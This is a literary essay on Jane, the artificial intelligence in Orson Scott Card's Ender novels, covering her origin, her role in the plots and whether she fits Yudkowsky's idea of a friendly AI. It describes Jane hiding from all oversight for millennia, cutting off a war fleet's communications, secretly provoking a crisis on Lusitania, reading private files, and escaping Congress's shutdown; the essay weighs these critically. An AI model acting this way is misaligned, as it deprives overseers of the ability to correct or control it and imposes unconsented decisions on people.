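# Jane, the artificial intelligence in Orson Scott Card's Ender novels

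## The Ender novels, the ansible network and Jane's origin

Jane is an artificial intelligence in the Ender novels of the American writer Orson Scott Card. She comes into being inside the ansible network, whose devices carry messages instantly between planets. For some three thousand years she hides there from everyone except Andrew "Ender" Wiggin, whom she talks to through the jewel, a small computer implant in his ear. She first appears in *Speaker for the Dead* (1986) and returns in *Xenocide* (1991) and *Children of the Mind* (1996).

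Nobody in the 1986 novel sets out to build Jane. Card explains how she arose in chapter 11, titled "Jane", and the explanation depends on details of the setting, including a war, an unusual rule about how fast things can travel, and a children's computer game.

### Ender and Lusitania

*Ender's Game* (1985), the first novel, covers the war. Humanity has fought off an insect-like alien species, called buggers in the early books and Formics in the later ones, and the military now trains gifted children at a Battle School in space to lead the next campaign. Ender is the best of them. He directs fleets through a long series of battles that he believes are simulations, the last exercises of his training, but the ships are real and receive his orders by ansible. He wins before he turns fifteen, nearly exterminating the enemy species.

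Ender later learns that the aliens had come to understand what humans were and did not intend to keep fighting. He tells their side anonymously in a book, *The Hive Queen and the Hegemon*. It changes public opinion so completely that people come to see Ender as a monster, and its unknown author becomes the model for a new vocation, the Speaker for the Dead. A Speaker studies a dead person's life and then describes it in public, including the discreditable parts. In the introduction to the 1991 edition, Card traces the idea to his dislike of funerals that make the dead seem better than they were. He adds that listing true facts would not be enough, because the Speaker also has to recover what the person meant to do. Ender becomes a Speaker. He also carries a cocoon holding the Hive Queen, the last survivor of her species, and looks for a planet where she could safely start again.

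Ships in these books travel close to the speed of light, so very little time passes for the people aboard. Ender has spent his adult life going from world to world on them. *Speaker for the Dead* opens about 3,000 years after the war, when half a trillion people live on the Hundred Worlds under a government named Starways Congress. Ender looks no older than thirty-five. He has outlived everyone he knew as a child except his sister Valentine, who travels with him.

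Most of the plot takes place on Lusitania, a small, Portuguese-speaking Catholic colony. The planet has a native intelligent species, the pequeninos, whom most people call piggies. Congress wants to prevent a second extermination, so it fences the colonists in, allows only one or two scientists to visit the pequeninos, and forbids those scientists to share technology or even ask questions that might reveal how humans live. Then the pequeninos cut open the chief scientist, Pipo, while he is still alive. Novinha, a young biologist who loved him as a father, calls for a Speaker. Ender answers from a planet 22 light-years away and reaches the colony 22 years later, though the voyage lasts less than two weeks for him.

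Card provides terms for discussing the question that Pipo's death raises. In chapter 2 a student of Ender's distinguishes the raman, a stranger of another species whom we still recognise as a person, from the varelse, a true alien with whom no conversation is possible. According to an invented letter at the head of chapter 1, the difference is "not in the creature judged, but in the creature judging". The characters apply these words to the pequeninos and to Ender's old enemies, but not at first to Jane, because they do not know that she exists.

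### Publication, and how Card came to write her

Card published "Ender's Game" as a short story in the magazine *Analog* in August 1977 and expanded it into a novel published in 1985. Tor Books published *Speaker for the Dead* in March 1986, and it won the two main prizes in American science fiction, the Nebula and the Hugo. SFWA, the writers' association that gives the Nebulas, lists it as Best Novel in *1986 Nebula Awards*, in a field that included Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and William Gibson's *Count Zero*. It also heads the Best Novel list in The Hugo Awards' *1987 Hugo Awards*. *Ender's Game* had won both prizes the year before, and no author had previously won both in successive years, according to the entry *Card, Orson Scott* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

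The 1991 revised edition has an introduction, dated 29 March of that year, in which Card describes how he wrote the book. He thought of *Speaker* first, but by the spring of 1983 he had decided it was unwritable because it needed a long, dull opening chapter to get Ender from the war to Lusitania. He proposed a full-length *Ender's Game* to his publisher mainly as a place to put that material. He then made several false starts on *Speaker*. In 1985 a friend, Gregg Keizer, said he couldn't tell Novinha's children apart. Card threw out nearly everything, gave each child a distinct character, and rewrote the whole novel in a month.

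Card says he has to plan a novel very well before he can write it, yet Jane was in none of his outlines. He had only given Ender a computer link in his ear and "didn't know it was a person." He says she "just grew" because he enjoyed writing her scenes with Ender. He also found her useful because her company livened up Ender, who could easily have seemed stodgy as a middle-aged man wandering about giving funeral orations. By the end she was one of the most important characters in the book, and much of *Xenocide* centres on her.

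This history is a reason for some caution about chapter 11. Card started with a voice in a man's ear that was fun to write, not with a theory of machine minds that needed a character to illustrate it. At some point he had to explain where the voice came from and why it cared so much about this man in particular. The origin story explains the voice's attachment to him more thoroughly than it explains where the voice came from.

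### The ansible

The word "ansible" comes from Ursula K. Le Guin. World Wide Words' *Ansible* quotes the passage in *Rocannon's World* (1966) where a character describes a machine that can speak to other worlds "with no loss of years". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ansible* records that Le Guin used the device in several stories and set out its imaginary physics in *The Dispossessed* (1974). In Card's *Ender's Game*, an officer gives the device's official name, Philotic Parallax Instantaneous Communicator, and adds that somebody "dredged the name ansible out of an old book somewhere". "Philotic" refers to philotes, fictional particles whose links carry the signal. Card has since said that he needed exactly Le Guin's rules for the device and saw no reason to invent another word for it.

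Under those rules, a letter from Lusitania reaches every other planet instantly, while a traveller from the nearest one takes 22 years to arrive. Anything the Hundred Worlds share must therefore pass through the ansible. In chapter 1, Pipo reflects that without it their common language, Stark, would split into thousands of dialects within a century.

Congress also governs through the ansible network. Card opens his chapters with extracts from invented documents, and above chapter 11 he puts an article by a member of Congress, Jan Van Hoot, on "The Informational Foundation of Political Power". Van Hoot argues that Congress has kept the peace for nearly two thousand years without great armies or fleets because it can cut any planet off from the network. A planet cut off would have only the science, art and entertainment it could produce itself, and no planet's people dare risk that. To secure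 this power, Congress has given computers control of the ansibles and the ansible network control of the computers, tying the two so closely together that "no human power except Starways Congress could ever interrupt the flow".

The word "human" in the extract matters because the text directly below it shows that Jane runs the traffic Van Hoot thinks Congress runs. Dates given throughout the book weaken his claim further. Ender destroyed the aliens 1,180 years before the Starways Code, the law from which the novel counts its years, and Jane woke within about a century of their destruction. She had therefore been inside the network for roughly a thousand years before the Code existed. By this reckoning, Congress has never had the sole control on which Van Hoot says its power depends.

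### How Jane wakes

The war left more than seventy habitable planets open to settlers. As colonists spread out, ansible traffic grew rapidly, and someone wrote a program to schedule and route it.

The ansible is instantaneous, but signals inside the computers that control it travel no faster than light, so even fetching an instruction from memory takes a little time. A single computer could therefore never keep up with the ansible, however good its code. Eventually a programmer thought of spreading the program across many computers, with its commands passing between them by ansible throughout settled space. A computer with a fast link could then read its next command from Earth, or from a planet like Trondheim, more quickly than from its own memory.

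Taken literally, this has a flaw, since the computer on Trondheim would first have to fetch the command from *its* memory, at the usual speed. Card doesn't address this. The idea works better if the commands are always moving between machines, which seems to be how he pictures the result. In the shorter account in chapter 4, Jane "first found herself between the stars", and the computers on the planets serve her as hands and eyes. He also mentions there that heat limits the memory and speed of an ordinary network. The ansible links every computer on every world as tightly as if they were in one room, so it allows something far larger than any single planet could house.

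At least one program in this system had the task of regulating and altering all the others. Jane began when some of the commands and data passing between ansibles resisted that program's changes. They copied themselves, found ways to hide from the regulating program, and eventually took control of it and the whole routing process without any human noticing. When they took control, Card writes, these impulses looked at the streams of commands and saw "not they, but I".

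Card writes that commands "resisted" and "found ways to conceal themselves", which suggests intention at a stage when no mind is supposed to exist. If a regulator keeps rewriting everything in a system, code that happens to escape rewriting and to copy itself will outlast its neighbours without anyone intending it. Something of the kind could account for the copying and perhaps for the hiding. It does not explain how a process that controls the network came to think of itself as "I", and Card simply states in chapter 11 that this happened. *Xenocide* gives Jane a quite different origin, and later books add further details that are hard to reconcile with the chapter 11 account.

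Jane cannot fill this gap. She never learned the programmer's name, and she suspects that several people may have discovered the same trick independently. She also cannot date her own beginning. Card compares this with the way people forget their first years, but Jane's trouble is an excess of early memories rather than a lack of them. She woke with every memory then stored in every computer on the network, including those from long before she existed. All of them were equally hers, and nothing in them marked when she began.

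### The Fantasy Game and the Giant's Drink

Within her first second, which Card likens to several years of human childhood, Jane found the memories that mattered most to her, those of the Fantasy Game, a program from the old Battle School. Pupils had played it on their desks in their free time, steering a small figure through a landscape that changed in response to their actions. The school had used it to teach them and to study their psychology. Jane adopted the game's past as her own and drew from its memories "her emotions and desires, her moral sense".

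Card adds that when Jane found the game, it was more intelligent than she was but had never been aware of itself, and that it became self-aware only as a part of her. In this account, the character needs both the game's intelligence and the awareness of the runaway commands.

Jane's most vivid memory was of a test called the Giant's Drink. A giant on the screen offers the player's figure a choice of drinks, and the figure dies horribly whichever one the child chooses, because the designers gave the scene no winning outcome. They wanted to know how long a child would keep returning to a hopeless game, and they read persistence as a sign of suicidal feeling. Most children gave up within a dozen attempts, but Ender kept playing. In *Ender's Game*, the chapter named after the test opens with two officers arguing over whether he is in danger. One of them mentions Pinual, a pupil who had also persisted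 with the test and who killed himself.

Chapter 11 of *Speaker for the Dead* explains how the program handled this episode. Ender kept trying things that the scene did not allow for, and each attempt forced the game to restructure itself and draw on other parts of its memory for a response. Finally his figure ignored the drinks, attacked the giant and dug into its eye. The game had no death ready for a player who did that, so it could only simulate the giant's own death. The giant fell over backwards, and Ender's figure climbed down from the table to see what was there.

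No child before Ender had got past the giant, and nobody had written what came next. The game could re-create itself when necessary, however, and it quickly began to produce new places. It analysed Ender and made these places for him alone, and they became so personal that he could hardly bear them. Ender's fantasy world eventually took up more than half of the game's available memory.

In her first second, Jane opened that store, the richest body of intelligent memory on the network. She remembered the years at the school as though she had been there herself, inventing worlds for Ender, and she remembered that he had changed in response to her as much as she had to him.

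According to the 1986 novel, no one chose Jane's values. The programmers who created the conditions for her wanted faster message scheduling. The psychologists at the Battle School wanted a test for children, and they never wrote the part of the game that shaped her most. It existed only because Ender, a stubborn pupil, broke the test while trying to beat a giant. Jane didn't make a considered choice either, as far as chapter 11 shows. She was drawn to the game because it held so much intelligent memory, and nothing in the chapter suggests that she compared its ethics with those of other programs.

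The commands that became Jane hid themselves and seized the network before there was anyone who could have a moral sense. Jane acquired hers afterwards, from the most absorbing thing she happened to find, the memories of the Fantasy Game. It is not obvious why these memories made her kind, since the game had killed Ender's figure over and over and, when he got past the killing, built scenes that hurt him. Card does not say which memories taught her right from wrong. The text suggests at most that the game had to pay very close attention to one person for years, and that Jane inherited this attention along with the memories.

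Jane now missed Ender, a feeling the game itself could never have had. She searched the settled planets and found him on Rov, the first world he had visited after writing his book, where he was already working as a Speaker for the Dead.

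## Discovery, shutdown and a human body: Xenocide, Children of the Mind and after

In *Xenocide* (1991), a Congress fleet is flying towards Lusitania, where Ender and the Hive Queen now live, because the colony refuses to hand over citizens who interfered with the pequeninos. The fleet carries the Molecular Disruption Device, the weapon with which Ender nearly exterminated the Hive Queen's species. Jane, who controls every ansible, cuts off the ships' communications so that Congress cannot order them to fire. To everyone else in the Hundred Worlds, the fleet seems to have vanished.

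### The investigation on Path

When its own inquiries into the missing fleet fail, Congress sends the problem to Path, a planet settled as a Taoist Chinese society. The most honoured people there are the godspoken, who are exceptionally intelligent and feel irresistible compulsions that they take to be the voices of the gods. Han Fei-tzu, the most respected of them, once devised a treaty that kept several colonies from rebelling. His daughter Han Qing-jao does most of the work on the fleet. When she feels impure, she kneels and traces the grain of the floorboards.

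According to SuperSummary's study guide, Qing-jao's servant Si Wang-mu provides the key idea in chapter 9, when she suggests that they look for whoever caused the disappearance. Qing-jao ignores her, later sees that she was right, and is ashamed of having slighted her and then used her idea.

The obvious suspect is Demosthenes, a political writer whose essays have been stirring up the colonies. Qing-jao works out that Demosthenes is Ender's sister Valentine. But Valentine has spent the last thirty years on a starship bound for Lusitania, and the essays have kept appearing. Something else must be publishing them and hiding their author.

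Jane's concealment exposes her because it is so complete. Qing-jao can find no trace of tampering anywhere. A human conspirator might alter some records, but they would eventually be found to differ from copies on other worlds. Only a program with access to every computer on the ansible network could hide its tampering so thoroughly, and such a program could also silence a fleet. The inference is good, but it shows only that something controls the ansibles, not whether that something is a person.

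### Jane lets the report through

In chapter 11 Jane reveals herself to Qing-jao, Han Fei-tzu and Wang-mu and asks them not to report her. She also tells them that Congress altered the genes of the godspoken's ancestors to produce great intelligence, then added a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder to keep them loyal. Disloyal thoughts set off the compulsions, which believers on Path take to be divine correction. Han Fei-tzu, who already had doubts, believes her, and his rebellious thoughts bring on an attack that incapacitates him. Qing-jao concludes that Jane is an enemy of the gods.

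Jane can still stop the report, but only by cutting off all communication from Path indefinitely, which she threatens to do. Wang-mu realizes that Congress would notice the planet had gone silent and would eventually destroy it.

Congress keeps its power by threatening planets with the same punishment. Jane decides against this, although her life is at stake, and lets the message through.

Jane's refusal to sacrifice Path puts her at risk and renews the danger to the colonists, the pequeninos and the Hive Queen on Lusitania. Once the report is out, she restores contact with the fleet, and Congress repeats its order to destroy the planet. Her choice is less reckless than it sounds because the fleet has not yet arrived and Congress needs months to prepare its move against her.

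Card first published this story as "Gloriously Bright" in the January 1991 issue of *Analog*. He then divided it among the odd-numbered chapters of *Xenocide* from 1 to 11. Tor published the novel's first trade edition the same year, according to WorldCat. The magazine version ends with Qing-jao's triumph, with Jane and Lusitania condemned and no hint of a rescue.

### Qing-jao and Wang-mu on whether Jane is a person

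Qing-jao argues that people make programs to serve, so a program that pleads for its life is like a servant who has forgotten her place. She denies that Jane has a will of her own or any awareness, despite what Jane says about her feelings.

Wang-mu, a servant, judges Jane by what Jane does. Jane could save herself by blocking the report, but only at the expense of strangers, one of whom is arranging her death. Wang-mu realises that Jane won't do this and says so in tears. She takes it as a sign that Jane is truly alive and capable of compassion.

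Wang-mu's evidence is better on Jane's values than on her awareness, since someone could presumably build a program that put human lives before its own survival and felt nothing. Qing-jao's argument is worse. It infers a thing's nature from its purpose, but in neither of the first two accounts of Jane's origin did anyone set out to make a servant. The argument also fits Qing-jao herself, whose intelligence and obedience Congress engineered for its own use. Card doesn't treat that irony as decisive. In the last chapter of *Xenocide*, after a virus has freed Path from the compulsions, Qing-jao chooses to go on tracing wood grain for the rest of her life.

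The quarrel resumes in the opening chapter of *Children of the Mind* (1996), this time between Wang-mu and Peter, a young man whom Ender has accidentally created. Peter calls Jane "a computer program with a bug in the id routines" and switches off the hologram she is speaking through. To Wang-mu it is almost as if he had slapped a child or beaten a servant. She tells him that people thought she, too, was a servant by nature and had no soul.

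### A second account of Jane's origin

Jane's chances of surviving without the network depend on what she is, and *Xenocide* changes the account of her origin. In *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), she began as commands that escaped a regulating program and later found the Fantasy Game. In *Xenocide*, the Hive Queen remembers her own species taking part in an earlier beginning.

Card had already laid some of the groundwork in the final chapter of *Ender's Game* (1985), where Ender comes across a place that the aliens built to match the landscape of the game, complete with the giant's corpse. They hid the Hive Queen's cocoon there for him to find. They had evidently seen the game in his mind.

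*Xenocide* explains how Jane came to exist. While Ender was at Battle School, the Hive Queens tried to reach him through philotic links, the kind that join them to their own workers. The Fantasy Game had already adapted closely to him, so they used it to make a bridge. They then called an aiúa, the core that makes something a living individual, into the bridge, as they do when they make a new queen. They wanted only a connection to Ender but, in the words of the fan-written Ender's Game Wiki, "inadvertently created Jane".

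This explains the source of Jane's sense of "I", the largest gap in the 1986 story. In the new version, her self comes from elsewhere, not from the computing, and takes hold of a pattern that is ready for it, as Ender's aiúa once took hold of a human body. This also gives a stronger reason for Jane's devotion to Ender, since the bridge existed to reach him.

A reader can partly reconcile the two stories. Perhaps the aiúa entered the game at Battle School and stayed there, unaware of itself, until the growing ansible network gave it enough to think with. Jane would then still have awakened as *Speaker for the Dead* describes, but she would already have existed. However, in the earlier story she finds the game's memories and adopts them, while in the later one they were already hers. The later story also leaves very little of her origin to be explained by the commands that copied themselves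 and hid from the regulator.

*Shadow of the Giant* (2005), part of a parallel series about Ender's Battle School classmate Bean, adds a third element to Jane's history. In it, the Fantasy Game is repurposed to manage Ender's trust fund. In the short story "Investment Counselor" (1999), Jane introduces herself to Ender as financial software. Together, the two works give her a much more ordinary past, in which people kept an old program running and assigned it to look after Ender before she became attached to him.

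In the 1986 account, Jane is entirely a machine mind. She consists of commands and data, with nothing added from outside, so if she is a person, a program can be a person. The trust fund fits this account and makes her slightly more like a product, though it doesn't rule out an aiúa. In the *Xenocide* account, calling Jane a machine is like calling Ender a body. The computers hold her memories and carry out her wishes, but an aiúa makes her a person, as it does for humans and the Hive Queen. She is therefore no longer an example of a program becoming conscious, because the program needed an aiúa first.

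Descriptions of Jane often mix different versions of what she is. Sci Phi Journal calls her "a supercomputer who possesses an aiúa", while SuperSummary places her in the philotic links between the ansibles rather than in the computers. The plot of the last two novels depends on the aiúa version, because Jane has to leave the machines altogether and remain herself.

### Travel through the Outside

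Aiúas come from the Outside, a realm beyond the universe, and Jane's friends on Lusitania work out that a ship could go there and come back. With Jane as pilot, people can travel as fast as ansible messages.

Wang-mu describes the method in chapter 1 of *Children of the Mind*. Jane pictures the ship and everyone in it as perfectly as she can, while the passengers hold on to their own sense of who they are. She then moves them all Outside and back into the universe wherever she chooses. Neither step takes any time, and distance makes no difference because the Outside has no locations. On Wang-mu's first trip, Jane makes the jump before Peter has finished asking for it, and Wang-mu is still waiting to feel the ship move when she learns that it has already landed on another planet.

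The picture has to be so complete because nothing Outside keeps its shape unaided. When Wang-mu calls it a place of nothingness, Peter replies that it is full of aiúas, which have no meaningful existence until some intelligence calls them and gives them form. If the pattern of the ship slipped, presumably nothing there would hold the ship together. Jane is useful as a pilot because her mind is large enough to keep every part of a vessel in view at once.

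The same property makes the Outside dangerous, as the passengers find on the first voyage, in chapter 16 of *Xenocide*. They have no destination and go because Ela, a biologist and one of Novinha's children, needs to make a molecule that she can design but cannot build. The molecule is part of an attempt to deal with the descolada, a virus that is deadly to humans but that the pequeninos cannot live without. Ela holds the molecule in her mind, and Outside it becomes real.

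Other people's thoughts become real as well. Ela's brother Miro, left with brain damage by an accident, has a vivid image of his former self. A healthy body forms to match it, his aiúa moves into it, and the old body crumbles away. Ender unintentionally produces young copies of his brother Peter and sister Valentine. Neither copy has an aiúa of its own. As Peter explains it, Ender's will now controls three bodies.

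Sci Phi Journal calls this ending a deus ex machina, which seems fair given how many problems a single trip solves. But the ending also sets out two rules that the next novel relies on. An aiúa can move to another body and remain the same person, and a body without its own aiúa can live as long as someone else's sustains it.

### The shutdown

Qing-jao had told Congress how to kill Jane. Technicians on every world would prepare computers free of her influence, then all switch to them on an agreed date several months away. The switch had to be simultaneous because Jane would presumably take over any clean computer as soon as it joined the old network.

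In *Children of the Mind* the process is more gradual. According to the publisher's description on Open Library, Congress is shutting down the network "world by world". As computers go offline, Jane loses memories and finds it harder to concentrate.

Moving a ship through the Outside takes all of Jane's processing power, so each world she loses brings her closer to being unable to fly ships at all. Lusitania depends on those flights. With only weeks left before the fleet arrives, the colonists are building small metal ships as fast as they can, and Jane is using them to take humans, pequeninos and Formics to uninhabited planets. She also flies Miro and young Valentine, who are searching for more planets to use, and Peter and Wang-mu, who are travelling among the Hundred Worlds to find the people who really decide what Congress does and persuade them to call off the attack.

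Sources differ on how much Congress knows about Jane when it shuts her down. The Kirkus Reviews review of the novel describes Congress as "unaware of Jane's existence" and merely wary of rogue programs, while the description on PaperBackSwap says Congress fears Jane and her control over all human communications. The Kirkus account cannot be quite right, since Qing-jao reported Jane. But Qing-jao reported her as a dangerous program and argued that there was nobody there to kill, so Congress could know exactly what Jane does and still not know that she is a person.

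### The mother-trees and young Valentine's body

Jane has an aiúa, so she needs something living that can hold it. If she were only a program, her friends would need to find her another computer, and no single planet has one large enough.

After Jane loses the ansible computers, she survives by taking refuge first in the pequeninos' mother-trees. Trees are a life stage of this species, and the mother-trees shelter and feed its infants. Their minds are simple but have enormous unused capacity, and philotic links connect them, making them somewhat like the network she has lost.

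The second refuge depends on Ender, who cannot care equally about his three bodies. His original one, now old and tired, is falling apart from neglect. When it dies, Jane guides his aiúa into Peter's body, where he goes on living as a young man who is no longer quite Ender. She takes over young Valentine's body. A human brain is far too small to hold the pattern of a starship, so she still borrows the trees' capacity in order to fly.

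By the rules of the novel, Jane has not driven anyone out, because young Valentine was Ender, in the sense that his aiúa controlled her, and he has withdrawn. But in chapter 1 Wang-mu argues that Peter must have thoughts of his own, no matter whose aiúa controls him. She throws a bee in his face and he ducks, although Ender, she points out, was light years away and not thinking about bees. By that test young Valentine was somebody too, with fears and opinions that Ender did not share, and it is less clear that she survives along with her body.

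Peter and Wang-mu get Congress to order the fleet to stop, but its admiral disobeys and fires the Molecular Disruption Device at Lusitania, believing that Ender would have done the same. Jane moves a ship carrying Peter and Wang-mu so that it encloses the missile in flight. She then moves the ship into the middle of the fleet, where the missile is disarmed.

Jane marries Miro under one of the mother-trees on the day of Ender's funeral, and Peter and Wang-mu marry there too. Miro had earlier been drawn to young Valentine, and the two had argued about it. Sci Phi Journal points out that because Valentine was made from part of Ender's aiúa, loving her really meant loving Ender. That problem disappears once Jane has the body, because Miro is then marrying someone with a soul of her own, who had already become his friend in *Speaker for the Dead*.

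### The Last Shadow

Card left the question of who made the descolada, and why, unanswered for twenty-five years. He returned to it in *The Last Shadow*, published in November 2021, which brings Bean's descendants together with the surviving characters from Lusitania. Bean's family has reached Ender's era by spending three generations on a fast starship, the *Herodotus*.

Jane recruits them to trace the virus, according to Manhattan Book Review's *The Last Shadow (Other Tales from the Ender Universe)*. In Publishers Weekly's *The Last Shadow* (2021), a simulation of Hyrum Graff, the officer who ran Ender's Battle School, summons them. The two descriptions agree if Jane is running the simulation.

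Jane, no longer in hiding, now has a human body and a husband. She instantly transports the investigators to the planet where the virus seems to have originated, and she keeps order among them. Den of Geek's *The Last Shadow*, an article sponsored by the book's publisher, describes her as "a properly strict mentor" to Bean's gifted and difficult grandchildren, and says she removes them from the work altogether when she has to.

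## Is Jane a friendly AI? Readings and objections

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the term "friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), fifteen years after Jane appeared in *Speaker for the Dead*. He uses it for AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. His FAQ defines it more simply as an AI that does what you ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and that causes no involuntary pain, death, alteration or "violation of personal space".

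Both descriptions concern behaviour. Yudkowsky says the term does not imply any particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Most of the document is still about inner workings, because he thinks designers should assume that nobody can control a very capable AI by force. He argues that safety has to come from what the AI wants ("If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost"), because an AI may become far more intelligent than its makers, and any method that depends on its being limited or misinformed will eventually fail.

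Nobody designed Jane's goals, so she wasn't engineered the way Yudkowsky proposes, but she could still meet his description of Friendly behaviour. He doesn't discuss her. His list of relevant fiction places "Jane, an AI" in Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels*, but the AI in that novel is named Jill.

Yudkowsky's comments on the film *Terminator 2* are more useful here. In the cinema version, the good machine picks up human behaviour just by being around people. Yudkowsky thinks the change is explained much better in deleted footage, where a boy switches on the machine's ability to learn and tells it to acquire human behaviour. Card's 1986 account of Jane is closer to the cinema version, since she picks up her moral sense from the Fantasy Game without being told to.

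### Ender and everyone else

Jane is clearly a friend to Ender, but that alone doesn't make her a friendly AI, since an AI could be devoted to one man and dangerous to everyone else.

There is a good case that Ender is all Jane cares about. For about three thousand years she has access to every computer on the ansible network, and Card mostly shows her using it for Ender. She looks things up for him, manages his money and buys him a starship. Even her hope of being known to humanity depends on him. She reveals herself to Ender because he wrote *The Hive Queen and the Hegemon*, and she hopes he will one day explain her to people as he explained the aliens.

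How Jane treats Path is the best evidence on the other side. When she lets Qing-jao's report go through, she endangers Ender as well as herself, because he lives on Lusitania and the fleet is heading there. An AI that cared only about Ender would have silenced Path to gain him whatever time it could. Jane gives up that time to protect strangers, including the young woman who is reporting her.

This may not have been the choice that would save the most lives. Lusitania is home to human colonists, the last Hive Queen, and the pequeninos, who live nowhere else. Jane seems to accept a greater danger to them because she will not cause Path's destruction herself. Many people would share that principle. But Yudkowsky's short definition includes both benefiting humans and not harming them, and it gives no rule for cases where the two conflict. It also mentions only humans, so it fits poorly with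 novels where two of the threatened species are not human.

### Jane without Ender

In *Speaker for the Dead*, Ender loses patience with Jane and switches off the jewel. She panics and has to reorganise her mind, because so much of her attention has been on him. Afterwards she forms a new bond with Miro.

Her devotion can therefore move to someone else, which is a little reassuring. The shutdown is a harder test because it takes away her memories, and according to the 1986 account, her moral sense came from memories. Even so, she keeps carrying refugees off Lusitania for as long as she can. She also keeps helping people after Ender's old body dies, and in *The Last Shadow* she is still working on the origin of the descolada.

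So Jane's values don't seem to depend on Ender's presence, though Card never leaves her without friends for long. He doesn't explain why her values stay the same, even though a mind that began by escaping its regulator might in principle rewrite its own conscience. The later novels offer an answer of sorts, though not one a programmer could use. In them, the aiúa remains the same individual when its memories and body change.

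### Deciding for other people

Jane's worst act is making sure Congress finds out that Miro and his fellow scientist Ouanda have been illegally teaching the pequeninos on Lusitania. She has calculated that the colonists need a common enemy before they will unite behind Ender and help the pequeninos. She does this without asking Ender or anyone else whose life it will upend.

The plan works in that the colony unites and makes a treaty with the pequeninos, but it also brings the fleet. Congress orders the arrest of the two scientists, and in chapter 16 Miro tries to escape over the colony's fence, whose defences leave him with brain damage that he still has in *Xenocide*. Years later, the planet survives only because Jane intercepts the fleet's missile. Much of the good she does in the later novels is rescuing people from a danger she helped create.

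Jane preferred a crisis because she thought it would be good for people, and that is a disturbing habit in something with her powers. A defender could reply that Congress might have discovered the violations anyway, and at a worse moment, but Jane was in an unusually good position to hide them.

Privacy is another difficulty. Jane could hardly help waking with everyone's files in her memory, but she continues to read what she likes, and hardly anyone in the Hundred Worlds can keep a file private from her. Yudkowsky says that an AI that violates personal space is not behaving in a Friendly way.

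On Path, Jane behaves much better. She argues with Qing-jao, tells her the truth about the godspoken, and then lets her make the wrong decision. About thirty years separate the two episodes, and a generous reader could take the change as moral growth.

### Correction and control

Ender can turn off the jewel, but that only ends the conversation. Congress can destroy the network she lives in, but would do itself enormous harm. Neither can inspect her goals and repair a bad one. Ender can tell her that she was wrong to expose Lusitania, and she may listen, but by then the order has gone out.

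Even the shutdown initially depends on Jane's cooperation, because Congress learns of her only because she lets the report through. She then doesn't retaliate or use the ansibles to hold the Hundred Worlds hostage. But she doesn't accept the shutdown either, and escapes it by moving to the mother-trees.

By Yudkowsky's reasoning, we should expect that nobody can restrain Jane, and this does not rule her out as a friendly AI. He wanted designers to assume they could not restrain an AI and to give it good goals beforehand. Nobody had the chance to do this with Jane. His example of a well-behaved AI is a traffic controller that, when asked to take the job, does it in the way that is best for everyone. Jane controls a civilisation's message traffic without having been asked and without its knowledge.

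The strongest argument for calling Jane friendly is that she could dominate humanity but doesn't try to, and that she risks her life for strangers. But people in the novels could learn that she was safe only by waiting to see what she did. Her exposure of Lusitania shows how badly that could have gone. Her conduct is mostly Friendly, with one very serious lapse, but nobody had grounds to rely on it in advance.

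### Attempted murder, or self-defence

If Jane is a person, Congress is trying to kill her and, since she is the only one of her kind, to wipe out a species. In Card's vocabulary she ought to be raman (an alien recognized as a person) and not varelse (an alien with whom no conversation is possible), since she talks fluently with humans. Qing-jao avoids the choice by denying that Jane is a living being.

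Card's rule that the difference lies "in the creature judging" counts heavily against Congress, which never tries to speak to Jane. "Murder" may still be too strong, because murder usually requires the killer to know that there is someone to kill, and Congress has a report describing a dangerous program. But the series holds Ender responsible even though he didn't know that his battles were real, and he spends the rest of his life trying to make amends. By that standard, Congress should at least have found out what it was about to destroy.

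But Congress has good reason to be afraid. It has discovered an entity that controls every message between the planets and has already used that control against a war fleet. Congress couldn't verify a promise from Jane to stop, because the evidence would pass through her.

Card makes this fear easy to dismiss by making Congress so bad. It engineered the people of Path to be obedient, and it sent a planet-destroying weapon to deal with a small colony. A decent government would probably also have wanted a network that Jane did not control, but it could have talked to her first and given her somewhere else to live before switching anything off.

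Jane is partly responsible for this too. She hides because she knows that people fear an intelligent program beyond human control. Hiding protects her for a very long time, but it also means that when Congress learns of her, it can connect her with little besides acts of sabotage.

### What critics have made of her

Critics have written little about Jane, mostly in passing, and Card himself hasn't added much lately. In a 2025 interview on The Rotary Spark Podcast, *#0030*, he calls *Speaker for the Dead* "the real novel", the one he meant to write, and talks happily about the computers he used to program. In 1983 he took a job for nine months as a book editor at *Compute!*, a magazine that printed programs for readers to type in, and one of his main tasks was to clean up amateurs' code so that it ran. That job may partly explain why Jane's origin story is so full of commands, memory and programs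 that alter other programs.

The British critic David Langford, who reviewed science fiction for the games magazine *White Dwarf*, thought Jane "unnecessary to the main action" of *Speaker for the Dead*. He has a point, since Card planned the novel without her, and its central mystery, why the pequeninos killed Pipo, doesn't need an AI to solve it. When Jane stops helping Ender, he can't get into his own bank account, but Novinha's son Olhado takes over his finances and computer searches, and the story continues.

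In the ending, however, Jane's exposure of the colony sets off the arrests, Miro's injury and the colony's break with Congress, and forces Ender to negotiate his treaty with the pequeninos under time pressure. Another character could have informed on the colony, but the story would then have been about a traitor or a spy. The Publishers Weekly review of *Speaker for the Dead* counts "a computer artificial intelligence" among the perspectives from which Card shows the meeting of the species. Langford's complaint doesn't apply to the sequels, where hardly anything happens without Jane.

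Sarah Kember, in *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, compares Jane with HAL, the murderous shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She sees HAL as artificial intelligence and Jane as artificial life, able to ask critical questions about her own existence. In an exhibition essay, *Soul Machine* (2002), Kember explains that classical AI research sought intelligence in the abstract, whereas artificial life researchers want to simulate or create life itself, and so to evolve intelligent beings.

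This suits the Jane of 1986 very well, since nobody designed her and she cannot say when she began. It suits her less well after *Xenocide*, which gives her an aiúa from elsewhere. Arthur C. Clarke's later novels also weaken the contrast with HAL. Kathleen Woodward points out in *Statistical Panic* (2008) that in those novels HAL recovers from what was really a programming fault and becomes a wise and deeply altruistic being. She says readers who stop after the first book are making a mistake.

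Woodward, who writes about sympathy for machines, argues that feelings such as love and trust can connect people to their inventions, and that each develops through the other. Jane and Ender fit this closely, since the game changed him as much as he changed it. Woodward is most interested in how Card came to treat a computer link as a person without deciding to.

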